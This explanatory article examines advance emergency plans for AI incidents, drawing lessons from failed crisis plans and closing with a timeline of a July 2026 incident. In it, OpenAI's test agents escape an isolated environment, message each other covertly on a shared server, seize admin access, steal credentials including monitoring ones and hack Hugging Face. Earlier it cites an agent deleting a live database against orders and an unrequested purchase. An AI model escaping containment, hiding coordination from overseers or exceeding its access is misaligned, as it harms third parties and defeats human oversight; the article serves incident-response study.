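# Advance plans for AI emergencies: how to avoid the failures of past crisis plans

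## What is an advance plan for an AI emergency?

An advance plan for an AI emergency is a set of decisions that a government or company makes before an AI system causes grave harm or escapes its operators' control, so that people have fewer decisions to make during the emergency. States have written such plans for floods, epidemics and reactor accidents for decades, but AI is a recent addition. In February 2025, China listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its National Emergency Response Plan, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Wasil, Smith and colleagues noted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

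Planning for AI emergencies is pressing in late 2026 because AI developers now leave long stretches of work to agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and its staff review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automatic monitors flag each week. Agents have also escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

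### Incident, emergency, loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts in a way that could have caused it. For example, a coding system wiped a company's live database after its users had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's web agent, Operator, bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Neither incident calls for an emergency plan. An AI emergency is an incident so severe or so fast that ordinary procedures cannot deal with it in time. Even a fault that engineers could fix in a week becomes an emergency if the harm spreads within an hour.

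Planners who think only about loss of control will miss other possible causes of an AI emergency. Wasil and colleagues worked through three scenarios, and only one involved an AI system escaping human control. In the other two, the AI did what somebody wanted it to do. A foreign actor stole a powerful model in one, and in the other, users got around the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

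The term itself has no settled meaning. At RAND, a US research organisation, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, apply it to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, prefers a scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) read 130 works on AI risk for Apollo, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They ranked these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun), and drew three degrees from the result:

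- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database and the unwanted purchase belong here.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. Containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment used to class a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range and four in the strict range.

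RAND's definition is a yes-or-no test of whether oversight failed in a dangerous way, while Apollo's measures how much damage follows and how hard it is to stop. If an agent copied itself to an outside server and engineers switched it off an hour later, RAND's definition could cover the incident, because oversight failed and the consequences might have been catastrophic. On Apollo's scale it would probably be a deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still, and reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

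Apollo's scale is the more useful one for matching a response to an event, but its makers admit it is rough. They used a single estimate of economic loss for both severity and persistence, so the scale does not measure the two separately. A copy of a dangerous model on a server abroad, harmless so far but very hard to remove, has no obvious place on it, even though early action would take the least effort in such a case. The dollar threshold is not firm either. Pistillo and colleagues, also at Apollo, call this year's incidents the first real-world series of bounded loss of control, but that label seems to rest on what the incidents could have led to rather than on $1.4 billion in losses.

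This matters because somebody will have to decide, on thin evidence, whether an event is the one the plan is for. Apollo Research (2025) warns in its summary of the work that lumping the degrees together risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

### Who would have to act

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, but the weights do nothing by themselves. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, separates the model from the program around it. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and ordinary software that holds the password to the mail account carries it out. People can therefore halt an agent by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection,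 whatever the model produces.

According to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator each control some of these switches, so each can stop part of an agentic system but none can stop all of it.

| Actor | What it can usually do | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trains the model) | Cut off accounts, or withdraw a model that it hosts | A view of the customer's machines; any hold on weights that others have copied |
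| Deployer (runs the model for some purpose) | Stop the agent's program and revoke its passwords | Control of the model, or knowledge of the same fault at other customers |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Isolate or switch off machines | Knowledge of what the software on them is doing, and why |
| Government | Give orders, warn the public, call in emergency services | Direct technical access, and sometimes the legal power |
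| Foreign governments | The same, within their own borders | Early information from the country where the trouble began |

A common commercial arrangement produces the split. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a set-up in which the vendor hosts the model and logs its use, while the agent's program and tools run on the customer's own infrastructure, which the vendor cannot see into. Each party sees only part of what happens, because the vendor sees the agent's requests and the customer sees what the agent does with the answers.

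Stopping an agent is harder still when several instances run at once, which they can do across companies and countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that stopping one instance halts the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or somebody can interrupt them too. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the developer has no account to close. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe, and it includes the open-source community among those responsible.

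A government may also have the legal power to order something that a company lacks the technical means to do. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The order's effect depended on which controls the company had already built.

### What a plan contains

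A complete plan has eight parts.

- Scenarios describe the emergencies that the planners have in mind. An all-hazards plan relies on them less, and starts from functions that many emergencies need, such as communication and command.
- Triggers are the observations or judgements that set a planned response in motion.
- Responses are the actions themselves. Planners often arrange them as a response ladder, from the mildest and most reversible to the most drastic.
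- Decision rights settle in advance who may take which decision, and who stands in if that person cannot be reached.
- Legal authority is the power to carry the decision out. Pre-positioned authority is power that lawmakers have enacted or drafted before the emergency.
- Communications cover who calls whom, over which channel if the usual one is down, and who speaks to the public.
- Rehearsal tests whether people can in fact do what the plan expects of them.
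- Revision changes the plan after a rehearsal or a real event.

Published work tends to cover only some of these. The criteria for national emergency capacity in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include an emergency plan that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios and reviews after incidents. Somani and colleagues found that in 2025 there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Perez draws attention to the conditions for restarting a halted system, which are easy to forget when the focus is on stopping it. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that international bodies keep protocols for cross-border incidents that they can use without a new agreement between states. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its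 crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI.

Preventive measures, such as testing a model before release or training it to refuse dangerous requests, make an emergency less likely, whereas an advance plan covers what to do if those measures fail. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides this work into detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to the one that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer-security incidents. Verification deserves its own step because the first signs of an AI emergency may look like an ordinary outage or an attack by a human hacker. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also treats incident response as a separate government capacity, alongside awareness of emerging risks and agile policymaking. Prevention and preparedness overlap in places, though. Wasil and colleagues count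 efforts to predict and prevent emergencies as part of preparedness, and a company that gives its AI agents few passwords both lowers the risk of an emergency and has fewer to revoke if one occurs.

A playbook is narrower than a plan, though people often use the words as synonyms. It is a written set of steps, roles and options for one kind of emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights. A plan may include several playbooks, along with the authority and contacts needed to use them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The experts may see a playbook as cheap to write and worth having, but of limited use without the rest of a plan.

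Finally, an exercise is a test that can show that a plan is bad or missing, but it cannot replace a plan. The most common type is the tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that would advise the president, and recommend a response to a sudden development in AI.

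### The first hours of an invented emergency

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to book shipments. A developer hosts the model, and the agent's program runs on machines that the freight company rents. At two in the morning, an alarm shows that the agent has found a payment card number in an old email, opened an account with a cloud operator abroad, and started copies of its program there. The copies reach the developer's model through new accounts, and nobody knows why the agent is doing this.

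The company's planners had imagined something similar and agreed that the trigger would be any activity by an agent on machines outside the company's control. The night supervisor can therefore act before she understands the cause. She holds the decision right to suspend the agent, and at ten past two she revokes its passwords. This stops bookings but not the copies abroad. The staff switch to a manual procedure that they keep for such nights.

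She rings the developer's emergency number. The head of security is on a flight, so the deputy named in the plan takes the call. He starts low on the response ladder, blocking the accounts the copies use and leaving the model available to everyone else. If the agent had taken the weights, blocking accounts would achieve nothing, because the copies could run without the developer, and he would have to move up the ladder at once.

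The copies have stopped getting answers from the model, but their programs are still on the foreign machines, with a working payment card. The cloud operator could isolate those machines in minutes, but its night staff sensibly won't do it just because a stranger calls and asks. The deputy calls his government's duty officer, who calls her counterpart in the other country, where an existing law lets an official order a machine isolated for 48 hours. The operator cuts the network connection and keeps the disks, which investigators will need.

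Before the ports open, one spokesperson tells the company's customers which bookings to distrust and what signs to look for in their own systems. The agent stays off until the developer and the freight company both agree that they have found every copy. A week later, they review the night's log and find that the slowest step was persuading the foreign operator that the call was genuine, which took fifty minutes. They update the plan to include a way to confirm a caller's identity, and invite the operator's night staff to the next exercise.

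## Why have earlier emergency plans failed?

The freight company's planners had imagined an emergency much like the one that happened, and the people on duty that night knew the plan. Real planners have often had neither advantage. Investigators have examined five plans in unusual detail because a disaster followed each: the US protocol for hijackings, a British and an American plan for pandemics, Japan's plan for protecting people near a nuclear plant, and BP's plan for oil spills. Swiss officials had a plan for the collapse of the bank Credit Suisse but chose not to use it, so it is debatable whether that plan failed.

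### The hijacking protocol

On 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, shared a hijacking protocol with NORAD, the military command that guards North American airspace. Under it, a controller who suspected a hijacking was to tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters in Washington. The coordinator could then ask the Pentagon's command centre for a military escort. The command centre needed approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense before the order could go down NORAD's chain of command to an air base. The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and track its course.

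This suited the hijackings officials had seen before. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* lists three assumptions behind the protocol: the aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, there would be time to go through both chains of command, and the hijackers would not turn the aircraft into a missile. Staff told a Commission hearing that controllers also expected the pilot to report the hijacking by radio or by setting the transponder, which identifies an aircraft on radar, to the code 7500. The two agencies had last handled a hijacking together in 1993.

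None of the protocol's assumptions held on September 11, 2001. The hijackers of American Airlines Flight 11 switched off its transponder, and the crew sent no code. Controllers realised at 8:24 that the plane had been hijacked, then lost several minutes notifying the layers of command that the protocol required, according to a CBS News report on the 9/11 Commission's findings. Controllers in Boston eventually skipped the protocol and called a military air-defence centre directly, which gave the military nine minutes' warning before the plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. The military had no warning of the other three hijackings until those planes had crashed.

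The Commission's staff called the protocol "unsuited in every respect" for that morning. It planned for the wrong scenario, and its chain of approvals would have been too slow for any hijacking in which minutes mattered. The most effective response of the day was an order nobody had given before. At about 9:45 a.m., an FAA manager told every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and controllers brought down some 4,500 of them without an accident.

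### Two plans for a pandemic

British officials had years to think about a pandemic but planned for only one kind. In January 2020, the government's sole pandemic strategy was a 2011 plan for influenza. It assumed that a new flu virus would spread too fast to stop, so it called for treating the sick, vaccinating people once a vaccine arrived, and encouraging everyone who was well to carry on as usual. It said officials could adapt the plan to another disease, such as the coronavirus disease SARS, but gave little idea of how.

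In *Module 1 report*, the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that the government "virtually abandoned" its strategy when Covid arrived. She also found that planners had given too little thought to preventing an outbreak from spreading, keeping the response proportionate, and the response's effects on the economy and people's lives. They had no system for testing and contact tracing that could expand to the size the country needed. They also hadn't examined lockdowns in advance, which Hallett thinks governments must do as long as a lockdown remains possible. When ministers decided in March 2020 not to let the virus spread after all, they had very few measures ready between advising people to wash their hands and ordering them to stay at home.

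Planning for influenza may not have been the decisive mistake. The plan accepted mass infection, and ministers might have abandoned it even if the pandemic had been a flu as deadly as Covid. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that the doctrine was wrong because officials had planned for the consequences of a disaster when they should have planned to stop it.

The American planners did name the right kind of virus. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, wrote its *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016) after the Ebola outbreak of 2014, and listed novel coronaviruses among the pathogens of concern. The playbook sorts outbreaks into four levels of threat. For each level, it gives the signs to look for, the questions to ask, the agencies that should answer them, and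 the decisions that follow. A cluster of cases of a new pathogen abroad is a sign of an "elevated threat", and a single case imported to the US is one sign of a "credible threat". At the "credible" level, the playbook recommends an early decision on whether to ask Congress for money.

The playbook had a usable trigger, but the government missed it. According to Axios' *Road not taken* (2020), the playbook called for officials to start gathering masks and gloves by late January. The US confirmed its first Covid case on 21 January 2020. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Historically Unprepared* (2022), the White House asked Congress for money on 24 February and made its first broad attempt to slow the spread on 16 March, 55 days after the first case. The government signed no large contract for protective equipment until 21 March. The committee's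 Democratic staff wrote the report about a Republican administration, but they drew on more than 90 interviews and briefings, and the dates are not in dispute.

Explanations of why the pandemic playbook failed differ, partly along party lines. One explanation is that no office was responsible for it any more. Officials briefed the incoming Trump administration on the playbook in 2017, and the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic. In 2018 John Bolton, the national security adviser, forced Bossert out and disbanded the directorate that kept the playbook, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. By May 2020 few people in power seem to have been thinking about it. The Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, claimed that the Obama administration had left no "game plan" at all, but retracted this within days, according to KFF Health News'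 *Evidence Shows Obama Team Left A Pandemic ‘Game Plan’ For Trump Administration*.

The White House responded that it had replaced the playbook. Its press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, called the playbook a "thin packet of paper" and pointed to a 2018 pandemic crisis action plan and a large exercise in 2019, The Daily Signal reported. The 2018 plan was a revision of one from 2013 and was designed mainly for influenza. It fared no better than the playbook. On 13 March 2020, officials issued a version for Covid that confirmed that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would lead the response. Five days later the president told the disaster agency, FEMA, to take over, which no pandemic plan had foreseen. One FEMA official remembered "reorganizing the government in two hours".

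A third criticism is that the playbook had too little in it. The Covid Crisis Group, a team of scholars led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission, wrote that it "did not actually diagram any plays". *Lessons from the COVID War* (2023), a review of the group's book on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes this with approval. Luciana Borio, who had directed medical and biodefence preparedness at the National Security Council, told the Senate staff that the playbook was a simple roadmap and not very helpful to public health experts.

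This last criticism seems to me too harsh on the document and about right on the preparations behind it.

The authors said openly that they were not writing a full operational plan. If the White House had followed their list of questions faithfully, it would probably have sought money and masks a month earlier. But it would still have started with 12.5 million N95 respirator masks, many of them expired, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7 billion in a pandemic.

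Unclear authority did further damage. When the government brought Americans home, CDC thought that HHS's preparedness office was in charge, while that office thought it was only helping. HHS lawyers then decided that the flights from Wuhan were an "evacuation and quarantine" rather than a repatriation, which put CDC in charge, though CDC maintains that nobody told it.

The US therefore had the same crude choices as Britain. The Covid Crisis Group traces the fights over school closures, lockdowns and mask mandates to missing preparations: "Without a more surgical toolkit, only blunt instruments were left."

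### The off-site centre at Fukushima

Japan's plan for a nuclear accident had a legal basis, designated staff and a building. A senior vice-minister would travel to an "off-site centre" near the damaged plant to run the local response. Staff there would collect radiation readings. A computer system called SPEEDI would forecast where the wind would carry radioactive material, so that officials could decide whom to evacuate.

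The emergency centre for the Fukushima Daiichi plant stood about five kilometres from the reactors. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power, telephone lines and most of the radiation monitors in the area, and damaged roads kept many of the designated staff away. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, although government reviewers had asked the nuclear regulator in 2009 to address the problem. As radiation rose, the staff abandoned the centre on 15 March and moved to Fukushima city.

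SPEEDI needed data from the plant on how much radioactive material the reactors were releasing, and the power failure had cut that data off. Technicians ran forecasts using an assumed release, but the government did not use them in its evacuation orders. Within a day, it widened the evacuation zone from 3 kilometres around the plant to 10 and then 20. Some residents fled north-west, where the plume later went. Even with the plant data, SPEEDI might not have kept them out of the plume's path. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator stopped using such forecasts for evacuation decisions because it considered them too uncertain.

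Officials did try to use this plan, but it was written for an accident that left everything outside the plant intact. Nobody had tested it against a disaster that damaged the reactors and also cut the roads and telephones. Workers inside the plant also turned to the severe-accident manual, but found no answers in it.

Japanese regulators deserve much of the blame, but the US took a similar approach. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that Japanese and US arrangements at the time shared many features, including set notification levels and guidance on the conditions for each.

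### BP's walruses

BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico was the poorest of the five documents. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found that the plan named a wildlife expert who had died years before BP filed it. The plan also listed seals and walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, as species of concern. Four other oil companies had filed almost identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

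The overstated recovery figure in BP's oil spill plan did more harm than its mistaken reference to walruses in the Gulf of Mexico. BP claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. On 20 April 2010, the company's Macondo well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers. The well took 87 days to control and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels, according to National Geographic (2011). At the rate BP had claimed, its contractors could have collected all of that oil in about ten days, but skimming vessels recovered only around 3 per cent of it.

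The companies had also prepared for a different kind of accident. Terry Garcia, a member of the Commission, compared industry and government to "an army always preparing for the last war". After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the industry successfully made tankers safer, but it did little to develop ways of capping a well a mile under water.

*BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (Legal Planet, 2010) reports that Commission staff found industry and government completely unprepared before the blowout, but thought the engineers' improvised work to stop the leak was impressive. Able people can do a great deal without a plan, as the air traffic controllers did on 11 September. But the engineers in the Gulf needed almost three months to stop the leak, partly because neither industry nor government had invested in the equipment beforehand.

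### Plans that reassure

Eleven years before the spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke offered an explanation in *Mission Improbable* for why a large company would file a plan like BP's. He examined plans for huge oil spills, nuclear meltdowns and nuclear war, and concluded that they had no chance of succeeding. He called them "fantasy documents". They symbolise control, order and stability to an organisation and its public, so they can be useful to the organisation even if they would not help in a disaster.

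Clarke thinks planning can work when an organisation has relevant experience. One that deals with small spills every month, for example, can learn from them. Organisations write fantasy documents when they have little experience but have to show that they are in control, often because they want permission to do something dangerous. Their planners then treat the unfamiliar event as a larger version of a familiar one. Planners for nuclear war, for instance, drew on evacuations before hurricanes.

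The people who write an unrealistic plan may sincerely believe in it. Clarke and Perrow studied the Shoreham nuclear power station, on Long Island near New York, where the owners had to show that they could evacuate the surrounding area. They argue that organisations use such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others. This also makes it hard for the organisations to learn, since people who believe in a plan have no reason to look for its faults.

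BP's plan fits the theory closely. The company needed a plan to satisfy a regulator, its competitors filed nearly the same text, and apparently no one at BP or the regulator noticed the walruses. Clarke applied his argument to the Gulf spill while the oil was still flowing, in the University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*.

The British strategy and the Japanese arrangements partly fit this pattern. Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, partly because it had a strategy. In Japan, questioning whether an accident might overwhelm the off-site centre also meant questioning whether the plants were as safe as their owners claimed. But officials in both countries intended their plans to work, and Japan had built the centre and trained people to staff it.

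The hijacking protocol failed for a different reason. It was out of date, though it matched the hijackings of earlier decades reasonably well. Nobody wrote it to impress the public, and controllers tried to follow it.

The American playbook does not fit Clarke's argument well, because every page was marked "Not for Public Distribution", and a secret plan cannot reassure the public. It became a symbol later, in May 2020, when former Obama officials cited it as proof that they had prepared, and McEnany held up a copy on the White House lawn and dismissed it as insufficient.

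So the theory explains one of the five failures well and two in part. It is also easy to apply too freely, since almost any plan looks like a fantasy once it has failed. A fairer test is to ask, before a disaster, what the organisation has bought, built or practised because of the plan. People could have found out in advance that BP's contractors lacked the capacity BP claimed for them, that the US had not restocked its masks, and that the Japanese regulator had not fitted the filters.

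Clarke's two conditions hold for AI emergencies today. Planners have few past emergencies to learn from, and developers and governments want to show that they have the technology under control. This is a good reason to check what supports an AI plan before being reassured by it.

Inquiries can also reassure. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that "lessons learned" reports often exist to prove that somebody in authority has done something, and deal only loosely with the real causes. The American record gives this argument some support. In 2006, a US Senate committee reviewed the response to Hurricane Katrina and identified four main failings, including unheeded warnings and poor leadership. Its staff later found the same failings in the response to Covid, and counted more than ten recommendations on health preparedness made since 2007 that nobody had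 carried out.

### Was the Credit Suisse plan a failure?

After the financial crisis of 2008, regulators made the largest banks prepare for their own collapse. A resolution plan sets out how the authorities can wind down or restructure a failing bank without a panic. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, turned certain bonds into new share capital and replaced the management, so that investors bore the losses. The plan was ready when depositors fled in March 2023, but on 19 March the government instead used emergency law to push through a takeover by UBS, the bank's larger rival.

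The plan can reasonably be called a failure. Regulators around the world had spent more than a decade building the system behind it, and in the system's first serious test, the people in charge preferred not to use it. The plan also lacked an important backstop. A bank in resolution may need a lot of cash at once, but Switzerland had no standing law that let the state guarantee that cash, so the government created one by emergency law in the bank's last days, as Swissinfo reported. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) found that the country's rules for big banks focused too heavily on Switzerland, whereas a plan for a global bank has to deal with its ties abroad.

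Defenders of the plan reply that it succeeded by giving the authorities a choice. The Financial Stability Board (2023) concluded that the system had provided "an executable alternative to the solution that they deemed preferable". FINMA similarly argued that its preparations had created options that did not exist ten years earlier, according to finews.asia's *Finma*. A government with a credible fallback can also negotiate from a stronger position with the only buyer.

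Both bodies were judging their own work, since the Financial Stability Board had designed the international framework and FINMA had drawn up the Swiss plan. Their claim that the plan was "executable" is also hard to check, because nobody carried it out. Huw Jones of Reuters noted that even on the Board's account, such a wind-down would probably need public money. The parliamentary committee, which had less reason to be lenient, criticised the preparations but agreed that the takeover was preferable to the alternatives, a finding that the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, repeated.

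On balance, the Swiss plan was incomplete, but it did not fail as the British strategy did. The Swiss authorities knew their plan, had it ready, and compared it with an alternative before choosing. British ministers dropped theirs and had to invent a replacement while the virus spread. Not using a plan is a bad sign mainly when nobody has read it or when no better option is available.

The American banks that failed the same month were outside the small group of very large banks that had most worried the planners, so the Financial Stability Board asked whether more banks should have to prepare such plans.

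### Seven ways to fail

Six cases are too few to show how often plans fail or which defect is most common. They are also a biased sample, because inquiries follow disasters and a plan that works may leave nothing to investigate. RFE/RL reported that General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the 9/11 Commission that the military did "very well" on 11 September at carrying out its plan for keeping the government running. His praise for his own service is weak evidence, but hardly anyone has studied that plan, whereas the hijacking protocol is well known.

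Hindsight also makes the planners' mistakes look more obvious than they were. It is easy now to see that hijackers might turn off a transponder, but much harder to say which of today's reasonable assumptions will look foolish in ten years. Most of these plans also had several defects at once, so no inquiry can establish what would have happened if the planners had fixed only one. The types below are therefore best used as a list of things to check in a new plan.

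| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | Planners prepare for a different emergency | Hijacking protocol; UK influenza strategy; BP, which had no proven way to cap a deep well |
| Plan unknown or unowned | Leaders do not know the plan, or nobody has the job of starting it | US playbook after 2018 |
| No usable trigger | The warning never comes, comes too late, or obliges nobody to act | Hijacking protocol, which relied on a signal from the pilot; SPEEDI without data from the reactors |
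| All-or-nothing options | Nothing is ready between mild measures and drastic ones | UK and US responses to Covid |
| Missing authority | Nobody has clear power to act, or each agency thinks another has it | Cash guarantee for Credit Suisse; US repatriation flights |
| Untested assumptions | The plan depends on supplies, buildings or links that do not exist or do not survive | Off-site centre at Fukushima; BP's recovery capacity |
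| Lessons not acted on | An earlier review found the fault and nobody fixed it | Filters at Fukushima; US mask stockpile after the 2009 flu pandemic |

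## How did the response work when OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI, which already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI's staff moved fairly quickly once they understood what was happening. They blocked the test by the day after the decisive alert and told the public a day later. But OpenAI employees had seen the first signs almost eight weeks earlier, and Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI did.

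Almost everything known about the response comes from OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August. OpenAI has obvious reasons to judge itself leniently, but the report ends with a timestamped log, so readers can compare its account with the recorded times.

### From the first signs to the disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find out the most its models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they could all reach a shared server that supplied software packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving one another messages on that server.

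Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

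Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. A rebuilt server came online on 6 July at 01:16 UTC, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

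OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, at 16:07, and the intrusion lasted until 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) publicly reported that an autonomous agent system had attacked the company, and that nobody yet knew which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

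On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about odd activity on the company's own systems. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also took over the machine running the package server and created an administrator account for themselves, which staff deleted just before one in the morning.

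On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. OpenAI learned from this that it was responsible for the intrusion, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The company announced this on 21 July.

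### Where the time went

| What went wrong | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to notice | Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11½ days |
| Failure to notice | First code run at Hugging Face, 11 July, 16:07 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Almost 8 days |
| Failure to attribute | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI recognises the link, 20 July | 4 days |
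| Failure to stop | Staff trace suspicious activity to the agents, 27 June | Staff take the server offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Failure to stop | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First stop orders, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Failure to stop | First stop orders, 19 July | Shutdown of a last overlooked model version, 29 July | 10 days |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed that the agents were out again. The alert went off because agents had attacked OpenAI's internal systems, in activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the break-in only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server.

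Hugging Face had the server name and OpenAI had the stolen credentials, so each company held part of the answer. They put the two together in a single exchange on 20 July. The disclosure of 16 July had mentioned that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a tool for security research, and OpenAI had been running a large hacking test that weekend. The connection is easier to see now than it was then, since several companies run such tests. Still, it suggests an easy rule for any developer's plan: when somebody reports an attack by unknown agents, the developer checks its own agents first.

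The failures to stop are more worrying in a way, because more monitoring would not have prevented them. On 27 June, the right people had the right explanation and let the test run. On 19 July, they took five and a half hours to act on the alert, a delay that OpenAI's report describes as "shortly after investigating the initial alert".

Shutting down the models took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all the work it knew of that involved the family of research models behind the attack, and had locked down their weights. On 25 July, it halted training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint, a little-used saved version from the same family. The company evidently had no complete list of where its models were running, and it could only shut down the copies it knew about.

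OpenAI's stop orders also came six days too late to affect the intrusion at Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators do not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face then removed what was left of the intruders from its systems. The attack therefore probably shrank for a reason unrelated to anyone's emergency plan.

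### Why the existing plan did not suffice

OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. The events of early July support this explanation, even though it sounds like an excuse.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff closed the security hole and removed the intruder, as defenders do when an outsider breaks in. They did this quickly and, by the usual standards, quite well. But the intruder was the product they were testing, and they started it up again on 7 July.

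Closing one route did not remove the agents' reasons for looking for another. The research model that led the attack had been in training while the message board existed, and OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings. Many agents also had tasks that were probably impossible, so they would still be stuck after the route was closed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

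An alignment researcher might have recognised this, but the people who understood the models' behaviour and the people who ran the response apparently did not share what they knew. The team that had spotted the message board in May did not convey its significance to the leaders handling the outage in July. Even the responders' finding of 27 June, eight days earlier, seems not to have registered. OpenAI admits that weak escalation of early signs contributed to the incident.

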